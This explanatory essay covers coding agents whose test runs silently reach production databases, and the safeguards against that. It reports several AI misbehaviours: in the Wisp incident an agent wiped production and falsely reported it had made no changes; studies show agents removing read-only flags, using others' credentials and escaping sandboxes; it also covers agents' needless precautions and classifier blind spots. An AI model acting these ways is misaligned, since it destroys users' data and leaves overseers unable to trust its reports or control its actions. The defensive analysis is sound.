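Suppose the online shop's suite rebuilds its tables at the start and then undoes each test's changes. The agent runs it on Monday and again on Tuesday. Apart from the time taken, both runs print this:

```
$ pytest -q
........................                              [100%]
24 passed in 9.14s
```

On Monday night a developer stopped the local database and opened a tunnel to production on the same port. The test password happens to work on both servers. The figures are illustrative:

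| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the settings | `localhost:5432` | `localhost:5432` |
| Program listening there | PostgreSQL on the laptop | A tunnel to the production server |
| Customers before the run | 12 invented | 48,210 real |
| Customers after the run | 0 | 0 |
| Exit code | 0 | 0 |

Tuesday's run would probably take a few seconds longer, because every query crosses a network. An agent has little reason to find that suspicious. Opening the .env file wouldn't help either, since it contains the same address on both days.

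### Unknown targets, unknown effects and unmade checks

Tuesday's run has an unknown target, meaning the agent doesn't know which system the command will reach. An unknown effect means the agent knows the system but not what the command will do to it. In other cases, the agent could easily have found out but didn't check. The PocketOS deletion followed such a missed check, described as "guessing instead of verifying" in the headline of Ticong's report.

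These problems need different remedies. Showing the agent the real address helps when it doesn't know the target, but not when it misunderstands what the command does. Better documentation can help with that misunderstanding, but only if the agent reads it.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) offers a useful standard for all three, which is that an agent should investigate until it knows whether the conditions for acting hold, and act only if they do. Refusing immediately also fails this standard because the agent hasn't established a reason to stop, and although refusing to run any test suite would be safe, it would make the agent of little use.

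### The Wisp incident

The clearest published example of an unknown effect comes from Wisp, which sells blog management software. The only source is the company's own account, published in July 2026.

A developer at Wisp had a spare Git worktree, a second working folder for the same project. Someone had debugged a problem there earlier and never deleted the .env file, which gave full owner access to the production database. Claude Code was working in that folder and picked up the credentials. It announced "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes" and seconds later ran this command:

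```
npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
  --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"
```

The command compares the structure that the project's migrations should produce with production's actual structure, which is a reasonable check. But it passes the production address to both `--to-url`, which specifies a database to read, and `--shadow-database-url`, which specifies a disposable database for Prisma to wipe and rebuild. Prisma therefore wiped production and recreated its tables, empty.

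The agent then reported: "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only."

The command ran at 14:32:39 UTC. Seventy-two seconds later, a returning user logged in and got a new account because the old one no longer existed. Wisp's staff found only three rows in the user table, all created after the wipe. Data in a separate part of the same database, which Prisma didn't manage, was intact. Wisp recovered the command and the agent's remarks from the session transcript.

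The comparison may have looked reassuring. Wisp doesn't give the command's output, but if Prisma had rebuilt production from the migrations before reading its structure, that structure would have matched the migrations.

Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* defends the agent, pointing out that "diff" sounds like a read-only command and arguing that the agent couldn't have known that the difference between staging and production mattered. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because the command used a variable called `PROD` and the agent called the database "Prod" in its own report. The agent evidently knew the target was production, but apparently didn't know what the shadow option does.

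The agent also skipped some checks. Prisma's documentation warns against using one address for both databases. Counting the rows in one table before and after the command would have shown that the final report was false.

The company's two articles differ somewhat on how the agent got its access. In one, the access came from the forgotten .env file. In the other, the company gave Claude Code production access after it had done well on staging. Both may be true, but it is unclear whether the developer knew this session could write to production.

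No test suite was involved, though the same command can run during test setup. Less than three weeks after Wisp's article, the same mistake caused the Supabase accident recorded by the AI Incident Database.

A tool can show an agent what a command would do before it happens. Madden explains that Prisma 8 labels every step of a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, in a form that other programs can read. When nobody is there to answer a prompt, its `db update` command lists the changes that would lose data instead of making them. Test suites have no comparable feature, and `pytest` will run a fixture that drops every table without warning.

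### How agents act when a target is unclear

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of operational task, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a development service. For each task, the researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction (2,208 in all) and kept the environment and the correct action the same. Some versions named one exact target, while others used a phrase that fitted several, such as "the old one". Five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, worked through the tasks in isolated containers with permission prompts switched off.

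When an agent acted on an exactly named target, it touched something else in 9.6% of runs. With the vaguest descriptions, this rose to 75.1%. Agents still acted on the vaguest targets in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the combination.

Agents acted almost as often when the instruction described a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it described a contained one (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but hardly more as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues explain that a vague target leaves the agent a missing fact to ask about, such as which of several branches the user means, but danger alone does not.

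This explanation matters for test runs because nothing appears to be missing in a leak. The user asks for the tests, the project has one test command, and the settings contain one address. An agent therefore has even less reason to ask than the models in the experiment did. The experiment's percentages don't apply here, because its uncertainty came from the user's wording rather than a misleading setting, and none of its models was among the strongest available by late 2026.

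The software around a model also affects how often it asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option.

That software can also check some of an agent's assumptions automatically. *StateMirror* (2026) treats each action as depending on conditions, for example that a file exists, and looks for false ones before the action runs. Its examples concern the workspace, such as its files, the current folder and the installed packages. Such a check could catch an agent running tests in the wrong folder, but to catch Tuesday's run it would need a condition about the server the run connected to.

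### Checks that agents skip

*SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a set of tasks that involved running or testing one function in a real project, which is the closest these experiments come to an ordinary test run. An AI judge read the logs and decided whether the agent had opened the files the function depended on. Across ten combinations of agent and model, agents failed this check in 51% to 98.5% of runs. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it in 73.5%.

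These figures overstate how often agents skipped reading, because the judge also failed runs where the agent opened more files than it needed. The models date from 2025, and the check didn't cover databases or credentials. Still, the results suggest that agents often run code without reading what it depends on, which in a test suite can include the fixture that erases the data.

Agents also made unnecessary changes to their environment, such as installing packages, in 0.5% to 53% of these runs.

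Telling agents to inspect the relevant files first helped only somewhat. Do and colleagues added this and other rules to the prompt and tested them with Gemini 2.5 Flash on all their tasks. The failure rate for reading files fell from 52% to 39% in the smolagents agent and from 60% to 56% in OpenHands.

### What agents do after a run is blocked

Suppose the shop's test database has stopped, and `pytest` prints "connection refused". No harm has been done yet, but the situation becomes dangerous if the agent starts looking for another address that works.

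Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied how agents behave when they can't finish a task without outside help. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and added obstacles, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

When an obstacle required outside help, agents had enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued until they reached the limit. In 3.89% of runs, the agent tried something unsafe after it had this evidence, such as guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials or disabling a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so most often, in 18.0% of its runs.

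Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person. This cut the share that reached the limit to 6.7% and the share with unsafe attempts to 0.68%. It also led agents in ten runs to give up on a temporary fault that would have cleared if they had retried.

All of these obstacles produced errors that the agent could see. A successful connection to production produces no error, so the study has little bearing on a run like Tuesday's. It is more relevant to the stopped database, and it suggests giving an agent an explicit way to report that it can't connect.

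An agent may also treat a deliberate restriction as a fault. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent needed to edit a read-only file. Each of the three models tried to get around the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra found and removed a flag that prevents changes to a file, then carried on without ever telling the user. When the project's instructions said that nobody may edit read-only files or change their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro made no attempts to get around the restriction, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 sessions.

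An agent could mistake a read-only database account or a blocked port for the same kind of fault. Stating in the project's instructions that the restriction is intentional can help, though Kimi K3's behavior shows that instructions don't reliably stop an agent.

In another scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Agents used the credential in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In some sessions the agent never came across it, so the rate among agents that found it may be higher.

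Telling the agent clearly what it may touch also helps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 ordinary tasks that gave agents opportunities to do more than they were asked, and tested four agent products in about 7,500 runs in total. In one scenario, Claude Code was asked to tidy a folder and deleted `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. In a paired comparison, Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt stated what was allowed, but did so in 17.1% of runs when that statement was missing.

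The agent product mattered even more. Rates ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but only from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) found a rate of 19.51% across 10,000 runs, but its scenarios were chosen to provoke this behavior, so that figure isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday work.

In these tasks, the agent could usually see what it was about to delete or change, but during a leak it can't. A rule such as "never touch production" may stop an agent from typing a destructive command, but it doesn't help when the agent believes the production database is the local one.

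### Can the agent simply ask the server?

A capable agent can write a query that identifies a server, run it and understand the answer. For a single database, this largely solves the problem of hidden targets if the agent checks before the first test run, uses the same settings as the tests, and has something to compare the answer with, such as a marker row.

Using the same settings is easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent runs this:

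```
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c 'SELECT name FROM environment_marker'
```

The shell fills in its own value of `DATABASE_URL`, which may not be the one the tests load, so the query can return `test` even if the next test run would erase production. The agent should run the query through the project's test setup, in a script that stops before any fixture runs.

If nobody has created a marker, the agent can look at who else is connected. In PostgreSQL, this query counts the connections to the current database for each user account:

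```sql
SELECT usename, count(*) FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE datname = current_database() GROUP BY usename;
```

On a laptop test database, the list of open connections will usually show only the agent's own. If it shows 40 connections from `shop_web` and two from `reporting`, the agent has a strong reason to stop. A short list is weaker evidence that the database is only for testing, because a live site may be quiet at night, and a connection pool can serve thousands of customers through a handful of connections.

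Other services are harder to identify. A queue may have nothing that marks it as test or production, and a mail provider may offer no harmless request that shows whether a key is live. An integration test can use several such services, and an agent that has confirmed the database is local still knows nothing about the others.

The agent also has to think to check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents recognized that they should have declined an irreversible action only after taking it. If an agent realizes this only after starting a test suite, the suite's setup has usually already erased the data.

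### Hiding a password can hide the target

To keep passwords out of text sent to a model, developers often prevent agents from reading .env files, or use a program that replaces secrets in command output with asterisks. But a connection string puts the password and the host on the same line, so hiding one usually hides the other. The agent sees something like `DATABASE_URL=********` and can't tell whether the database is on a laptop or a production server.

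The test process still receives the full string, so the agent has only lost its best clue about where the run goes.

Removing a production credential prevents tests from using it, while merely hiding it from the agent does not. Wisp now keeps its owner credentials outside the agent's working folder and gives the agent a read-only database account. With that account, the command from the incident would have failed whatever the agent believed about it.

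Tests still need a password for the test database, and the project can hide that while showing the address. If the shop keeps its connection string in `shop/settings.py`, these lines in the top-level `conftest.py` add the host and database name to the end of each run's output:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit
from shop.settings import DATABASE_URL

def pytest_terminal_summary(terminalreporter):
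    db = urlsplit(DATABASE_URL)
    terminalreporter.write_line(f"Database: {db.hostname}{db.path}")
```

The line appears even when the agent runs `pytest -q`, which leaves out pytest's usual header. It comes at the end, so it is also likely to remain if the harness cuts the middle out of long output. But by then the tests have run, and it is too late to prevent damage the first time. The line would reveal a production address in the settings, but it shows `localhost` when the connection goes through a tunnel, so it would not reveal the cause of Tuesday's accident.

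### What constant checking costs

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of having agents check everything before every command. It used 200 pairs of coding tasks built from 50 real projects. The two tasks in a pair differed by one fact, which made a precaution unnecessary in one of them. For example, the project might show that a file is easy to regenerate, so the agent doesn't need to back it up. Four Claude models in Claude Code and four GPT models in Codex completed 9,600 runs.

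Even when the relevant fact was visible to them, agents took the unnecessary precaution in between 11.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 58.7% (Claude Opus 5) of runs. They still completed the task in 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary precautions.

Twenty developers rated 800 of the successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. Runs with needless precautions averaged 2.58 on a five-point scale, and the developers would have accepted the work unchanged in 38% of them. The other runs averaged 3.85, and the developers would have accepted the work unchanged in 78%.

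One short query to a database costs much less than many of the precautions in this study, which included repeated tests, extra backups and requests to confirm decisions the user had already made. The results are a better guide to what happens if someone instructs an agent to "verify everything". When the task set a limit on checking, such as how many times to repeat a test, agents went past it in 26.4% of runs. When the limit was missing, they did the same extra checking in 78.5%. An instruction to check the test database should therefore also tell the agent when to stop:

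```
Run scripts/check_target before the first test run of a session,
and again after any change to settings, containers or tunnels.
If it fails, stop and ask. Otherwise do not repeat it.
```

ParanoiaEval is also limited because the facts it gave agents were always true, so the agents that trusted them did best. In a real project, the README may still describe a database as disposable long after someone has changed the address. An agent that scores well on ParanoiaEval could believe the README and skip the check it needed to make.

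The standard rule is to check the target when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the check will reveal a wrong target, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *c* is its cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the loss would be $200,000, the check is worth up to $20, far more than a query costs. If the worst outcome is a minute spent rebuilding invented data, even a quick check may not be worthwhile.

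After one successful check, *p* falls almost to zero and stays there until something changes, but the agent can't see every change. On Monday night a developer opened the tunnel in another terminal, and nothing in the agent's session showed it. A check in the test setup would have caught this, because it runs every time before any fixture erases data, whether or not the agent remembers to check. It takes milliseconds.

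## How often damage occurs and what command approval prevents

How much checking a test run deserves depends partly on how often coding agents do lasting damage. The best available count comes from Tang and colleagues, who found only 11 hard-to-reverse cases in 20,574 real sessions. This is reassuring about coding agents in general but a poor guide to how often leaks occur.

### Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions

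The sessions came from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their logs public. Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They worked in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence.
2. In a second pass, the model discarded claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 of 29,896.
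3. The model labeled each remaining episode with its cause, its severity and what it had damaged.

Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

| Severity | Share of episodes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.08% | 13 |
| Lost effort or trust only | 90.50% | 14,587 |
| Damage to a system, easily reversed | 8.44% | 1,361 |
| Damage to a system, hard to reverse | 0.07% | 11 |
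| Impossible to judge from the log | 0.91% | 147 |

In a typical episode in the second row, an agent says a feature works when it doesn't. In most of the 11 serious cases, an agent did something it had no permission to do, such as finalizing a release without confirmation or deleting uncommitted work.

Five of the 11 damaged something outside the project. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the Terraform settings for Cognito, the Amazon service that held the site's user accounts. After the developer complained that the change had destroyed existing users' data, the agent prepared another change that would have deleted the accounts again.

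Dividing the sessions by the cases gives a rough rate:

```
20,574 sessions / 11 cases        = about 1,870 sessions per case
1,870 sessions / 200 sessions a day = about 9 days per case
```

A company whose developers start 200 sessions a day would therefore expect a hard-to-reverse case about every nine days, or roughly 39 a year.

The rate is uncertain because it is based on only eleven cases. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the count is about 5.5 to 19.7, which is one case per 1,045 to 3,750 sessions, or one every 5 to 19 days for the same company. The true uncertainty is wider because episodes tend to cluster. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any.

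The severity labels are also unreliable. They matched the experts' labels in only 64% of a sample of 100 episodes, and the two experts agreed with each other in only 71%. If 1% of the cases labeled "easily reversed" were hard to reverse, the number of hard-to-reverse cases would rise from 11 to about 25. Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 and put the hard-to-reverse share below 2%. That confirms such cases are uncommon, but it is also consistent with a rate many times higher than 0.07%.

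Damage outside the project was more common when developers used an agent from the command line than from a code editor. It occurred in 34 of the 435 episodes with system damage in command-line sessions (7.82%) and 15 of the 937 in editor sessions (1.60%). That is about one episode per 245 command-line sessions and one per 815 editor sessions. Most of this damage was easy to reverse.

Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents do more deployment, version control and calls to outside services than agents in editors. The two groups also used different agents for different work, and the command-line sessions were longer, so switching to an editor wouldn't necessarily make the same task safer.

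### Why this is not a rate of test leaks

The study includes only problems that a developer objected to in the conversation. A leak can produce ordinary test results, so the developer may not discover the damage until customers complain, perhaps after the session has ended. The log would then contain a successful test run and no objection.

The study has no category for leaks. The closest is operational errors, which make up 2.87% of episodes. This category includes checks that an agent ran against the wrong target, but it also includes wrong file paths and commands written for the wrong shell, most of which do no harm.

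The sample is also limited to developers who chose to publish their logs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it underrepresents private projects and work inside organizations. Those are the settings where an agent is most likely to be able to reach a production database.

Even a perfect count of leaks across all sessions would be hard to apply to one project, because the danger depends far more on the project's settings than on how often its tests run. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run tests learns more from inspecting the project's setup than from any published leak rate.

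Counting such accidents is difficult even with complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million found no others of similar severity. These figures can't be used to estimate how often developers' own test runs reach real systems, because the transcripts came largely from evaluations and model training.

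### Tests of destructive actions in recent models

AI companies test for destructive behavior before releasing a model and publish results in a system card, a safety report on that model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates from a test of destructive actions in production. Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, failed 0.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion, failed 8.2%, and Opus 4.5 failed 25.0%.

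Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware these actions went beyond what was acceptable.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the most recent figures. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The rate in everyday use would presumably be lower, since few ordinary tasks require an escape. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was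 being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

OpenAI has reported similar progress. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra set off about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. Without the starting number, this comparison doesn't give a rate.

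These results concern actions a model chooses, such as deleting data or using a credential it shouldn't, not ordinary test runs with a hidden target. To measure leaks, a company would have to give the model a project whose normal test command reaches a disguised production database, then count how often the model checks the target before running the command.

### What people catch

If the agent can't be relied on to notice the danger, the next safeguard is a person or program that reviews its commands. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may have more preferences about plans than about single commands, but the difference suggests that they read some requests more closely than others.

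By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 43% of users have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command beginning with `python`. That rule lets the agent run `python -m pytest` without asking, but also any Python script that drops a database.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each tester's session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time.

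Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier, a second AI model that judges each action, replaces most permission prompts. It blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the classifier and a tired human reviewer had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier alone.

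The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They might have been more careful with their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them. But people working on their own projects also have long sessions, and an agent that edits and tests repeatedly can produce 50 prompts quickly.

### What the classifier catches

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how severe the harm in each session was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

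These percentages can't be applied to all sessions, because Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions that its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, the overall rates of serious harm would be 0.063% and 0.072%, slightly lower with manual approval. Users also choose their own mode, so people who approve commands by hand may be doing different work from those who use auto mode.

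The classifier did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier let through 17% of these actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

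The 17% figure for the real cases isn't directly comparable to the 11% of planted commands that the classifier missed in the tester experiment. The real cases were ambiguous, while the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and Anthropic changed the classifier between the two tests.

Anthropic is measuring its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without interruption. But an outside research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers, and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier and retested it after Anthropic made changes. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, said the day after the announcement that auto mode is clearly better than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted more independent confirmation and pointed to the 11% that still got through.

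The evidence is good enough to prefer the classifier to a person who clicks through prompts all day, but Anthropic doesn't consider the classifier a replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure.

### Why a test command defeats both

The planted commands looked dangerous, whereas `pytest` looks the same wherever it connects. If a reviewer sees only the command, its chance of blocking a leak must equal its chance of blocking a harmless run:

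```
P(block | leak) = P(block | harmless run)
```

Suppose a team's agents run the tests 10,000 times, and ten of those runs would reach production. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, it would block about 40 of the test runs, with about a 4% chance of stopping even one of the ten. To stop 89% of the runs that would reach production, it would have to block 89% of all runs, or 8,900, which would make the run-test-fix loop useless.

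Along with the command it is judging, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions. If the agent itself opened a tunnel to production, the classifier's input includes that command. If the agent wrote a fixture earlier in the session that drops every table, the classifier may take that into account too, because Anthropic instructs it to judge what a script does and not just the command that starts it.

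But Anthropic withholds command output and the contents of files the agent reads from the classifier, partly so that hostile text in a file can't influence the decision. The classifier therefore can't detect a production address in .env, a fixture that a colleague wrote last year or a tunnel opened in another terminal. Anthropic wants it to catch honest mistakes, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test one, but when a test run reaches a real system, the classifier usually lacks the same fact the agent lacked.

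Auto mode may not review the test command at all. It ignores exemptions that allow almost any program to run, but it keeps narrow ones. If a user has exempted only `pytest`, the command can run without review.

### What would help a person or a classifier

A person could make a real decision if the permission prompt showed where the run leads. For the online shop, it might look like this:

```
Command:   pytest
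Database:  shop at 10.0.4.7
Marker:    production
Setup:     drops and rebuilds all tables
```

The software around the agent could fill in the middle two lines by running the project's own target check before asking for approval. The team would have to supply the last line, since no general tool can reliably work out what a fixture will do. Most people would refuse this request even when tired.

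Users would stop reading the prompt if it appeared before every run with the marker `test`. The software should show it only when the marker is something else or missing. Users are much more likely to notice a prompt that appears twice a year than one that appears fifty times in an afternoon.

A classifier needs the same facts, and Anthropic already supplies similar ones for other commands. It now gives the classifier the repository's current status before `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The share of missed attacks in the Apollo tests fell from 12% to 7%, and Anthropic attributes much of that improvement to giving the classifier more context of this kind. Those attacks were artificial and did not involve test databases, so the size of the improvement may differ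 for real commands that reach them.

The software should collect these facts itself rather than rely on the agent's description, which may be wrong. It should send the classifier only a fixed value such as `test` or `production`, because free text from a database could contain instructions meant to mislead the classifier.

With a reliable marker, a classifier adds little to the decision whether to allow a run. A short script can stop every run whose marker isn't `test`, and it gives the same answer every time. A classifier is more useful for commands whose purpose is ambiguous.

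### Lists of forbidden commands

A list of forbidden commands works by matching text. Suppose the shop's list contains `DROP SCHEMA`, and its test suite starts by dropping the schema:

```
psql -c 'DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE'   # blocked
python scripts/reset_db.py             # runs
make test                              # runs
pytest                                 # runs
```

All four commands can erase the same tables. Adding `pytest` to the approval list would make every test run wait for approval, while adding only `reset_db.py` would let the other two run without it. Prisma's consent rule has a similar weakness because it depends on which command the agent runs, not on which database the command reaches.

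Such a list is still useful for destructive commands that an agent types directly, such as `terraform destroy`. Claude Code also lets organizations add rules that auto mode will never override, even when a user asks for the action. But a rule can match only what someone thought of in advance. Anthropic likewise says it expects its own list of overly broad exemptions always to be incomplete.

For test runs, listing targets is better than listing commands. A list of permitted test databases is safer than a list of forbidden servers, because forgetting an entry blocks a harmless run instead of allowing a dangerous one. Like the marker check, the check against this list belongs in the test setup, because the command line doesn't contain the database's address.

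### Written instructions

An agent can apply instructions to commands nobody listed. One weakness of instructions is that agents don't always follow them. In the study by Tang and colleagues, breaking a developer's explicit rule was the most common kind of problem. It appeared in 38% of the episodes that developers complained about and 49% of those in command-line sessions, and its share grew over time even as the overall rate of problems fell. These percentages don't measure how often agents break a given rule, because they leave out episodes without complaints.

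Newer models may be better at following explicit constraints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore them. Anthropic also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorized. Even at that rate, incidents could add up, because an agent's session can contain hundreds of responses and an organization may run thousands of sessions.

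Even a perfectly obedient agent can't apply a rule about production to a run it believes is local. An instruction becomes useful when it names something the agent can observe:

```
Run the tests only through scripts/test.
It refuses to start unless the database marker is "test".
If it refuses, report the message and stop. Do not change the marker,
the connection settings or the script.
```

The script provides most of the protection here. The written rule tells the agent not to bypass the script, which is simpler than asking it to recognize a production database. An agent that ignores the rule and runs `pytest` directly would skip the check, so the check should also run inside the test setup.

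Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to production infrastructure. That is sensible for a deployment, but when a test run reaches production by accident, nobody knows there is a change to review. Willison raises the related problem of a malicious package whose instructions require the agent to fetch files before it runs the test suite. The fetch command looks like routine preparation, but the program it starts steals data. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

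## Isolating the test run and checking the isolation

Code that an agent writes or runs can use any files, credentials and network its environment offers, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out. Isolating a test run therefore means controlling what that environment contains. Each of these five steps removes at least one of the four conditions for damage:

| Step | Condition it removes | What can still cause a leak |
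|---|---|---|
| 1. Start with no environment variables | Addresses and permissions inherited from the terminal | Files in the project that supply them again |
| 2. Add only test values | Addresses and permissions that a .env file would fill in | A loader that lets files override existing variables |
| 3. Supply a disposable database | An operation with consequences, for the database | Mail, payments and other services |
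| 4. Block outbound connections except named ones | The network route | A provider that serves test and live accounts at one address |
| 5. Use accounts that production doesn't recognize | Permission to act | Services that require no credential |

Steps 1 and 2 belong together. By default, dotenv takes any variable missing from the environment from .env, so emptying the environment alone can make things worse.

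### One file for the first four steps

For the online shop, a Docker Compose file covers most of the work:

```yaml
# compose.test.yaml
services:
  db:
    image: postgres:17
    environment:
      POSTGRES_USER: shop_test
      POSTGRES_PASSWORD: only-for-tests
      POSTGRES_DB: shop_test
    volumes: ["./test-db/init:/docker-entrypoint-initdb.d:ro"]
    healthcheck:
      test: ["CMD", "pg_isready", "-h", "127.0.0.1", "-U", "shop_test"]
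      interval: 1s
      retries: 30
    networks: [tests]
  tests:
    build: .
    command: pytest
    environment:
      DATABASE_URL: postgresql://shop_test:only-for-tests@db/shop_test
      STRIPE_KEY: sk_test_placeholder
    depends_on:
      db: { condition: service_healthy }
    networks: [tests]
networks:
  tests:
    internal: true
```

This command runs the suite:

```
docker compose -f compose.test.yaml run --rm --build tests
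```

The `tests` container gets the two variables listed here and any that its image sets, but not the terminal's. The `db` container holds a new PostgreSQL server, and a script in `test-db/init` gives its database the `test` marker. The last line puts both containers on a network with no route to the internet or the company's servers. Running `docker compose -f compose.test.yaml down -v` deletes the database.

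A `.env` file can still get into the image if the project's build instructions copy the whole folder, so `.dockerignore` should contain `**/.env*`. The build has normal network access because it has to download packages, so it should never run tests or migrations.

Without Docker, `env -i` starts a program with no variables except those on the command line. Here `TEST_URL` holds the test database's address:

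```
env -i PATH="$PATH" HOME="$(mktemp -d)" \
  DATABASE_URL="$TEST_URL" python -m pytest
```

The empty home folder hides saved AWS profiles and the selected Kubernetes context. It doesn't hide SSH keys, because `ssh` looks up the user's real home folder, and it doesn't restrict network access.

### Named exceptions and separate accounts

Some tests need an outside service, such as a payment provider's test mode. The team can allow that service's host through a filtering proxy, but the host name alone doesn't distinguish test requests from live ones. Stripe accepts both test and live keys at `api.stripe.com`, so a test run that can reach that host can make real charges if it has a live key.

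Step 5 gives each environment its own user names, passwords and cloud accounts, and production has no record of the test ones. If a test run connects to a production address by mistake, its login is rejected. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* calls separate credentials for development, staging and production especially valuable, but adds that development credentials are still secrets. Separate accounts don't help with a chat webhook or an internal cache that has no password, so only the blocked route protects those.

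### Choosing the database

| Choice | Setup cost | Realism | What it still exposes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container with a fresh database | Low if the migrations work | Real database engine, invented data | Any other service the tests can reach | Tests pass, but the code breaks on real data |
| Database branch | Higher: a provider that supports branches, plus rules for masking data | Production's structure, data and size | Personal data, stored tokens and unsent messages | Masking misses a column, or a script connects to the original |
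| Shared test server | Low for each developer, but someone has to maintain it | Real engine, data that drifts from production's | Colleagues' work and anything copied from production | One run erases data that another is using |
| Read-only production access | Low: one account | Exact | Every record the account can read | The suite can't write, or the account has more rights than anyone thought |

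A shared server works poorly for agents because they run tests so often. If one agent's fixture empties the orders table while another agent's test is running, the second agent sees a failure and may try to fix code that was already correct.

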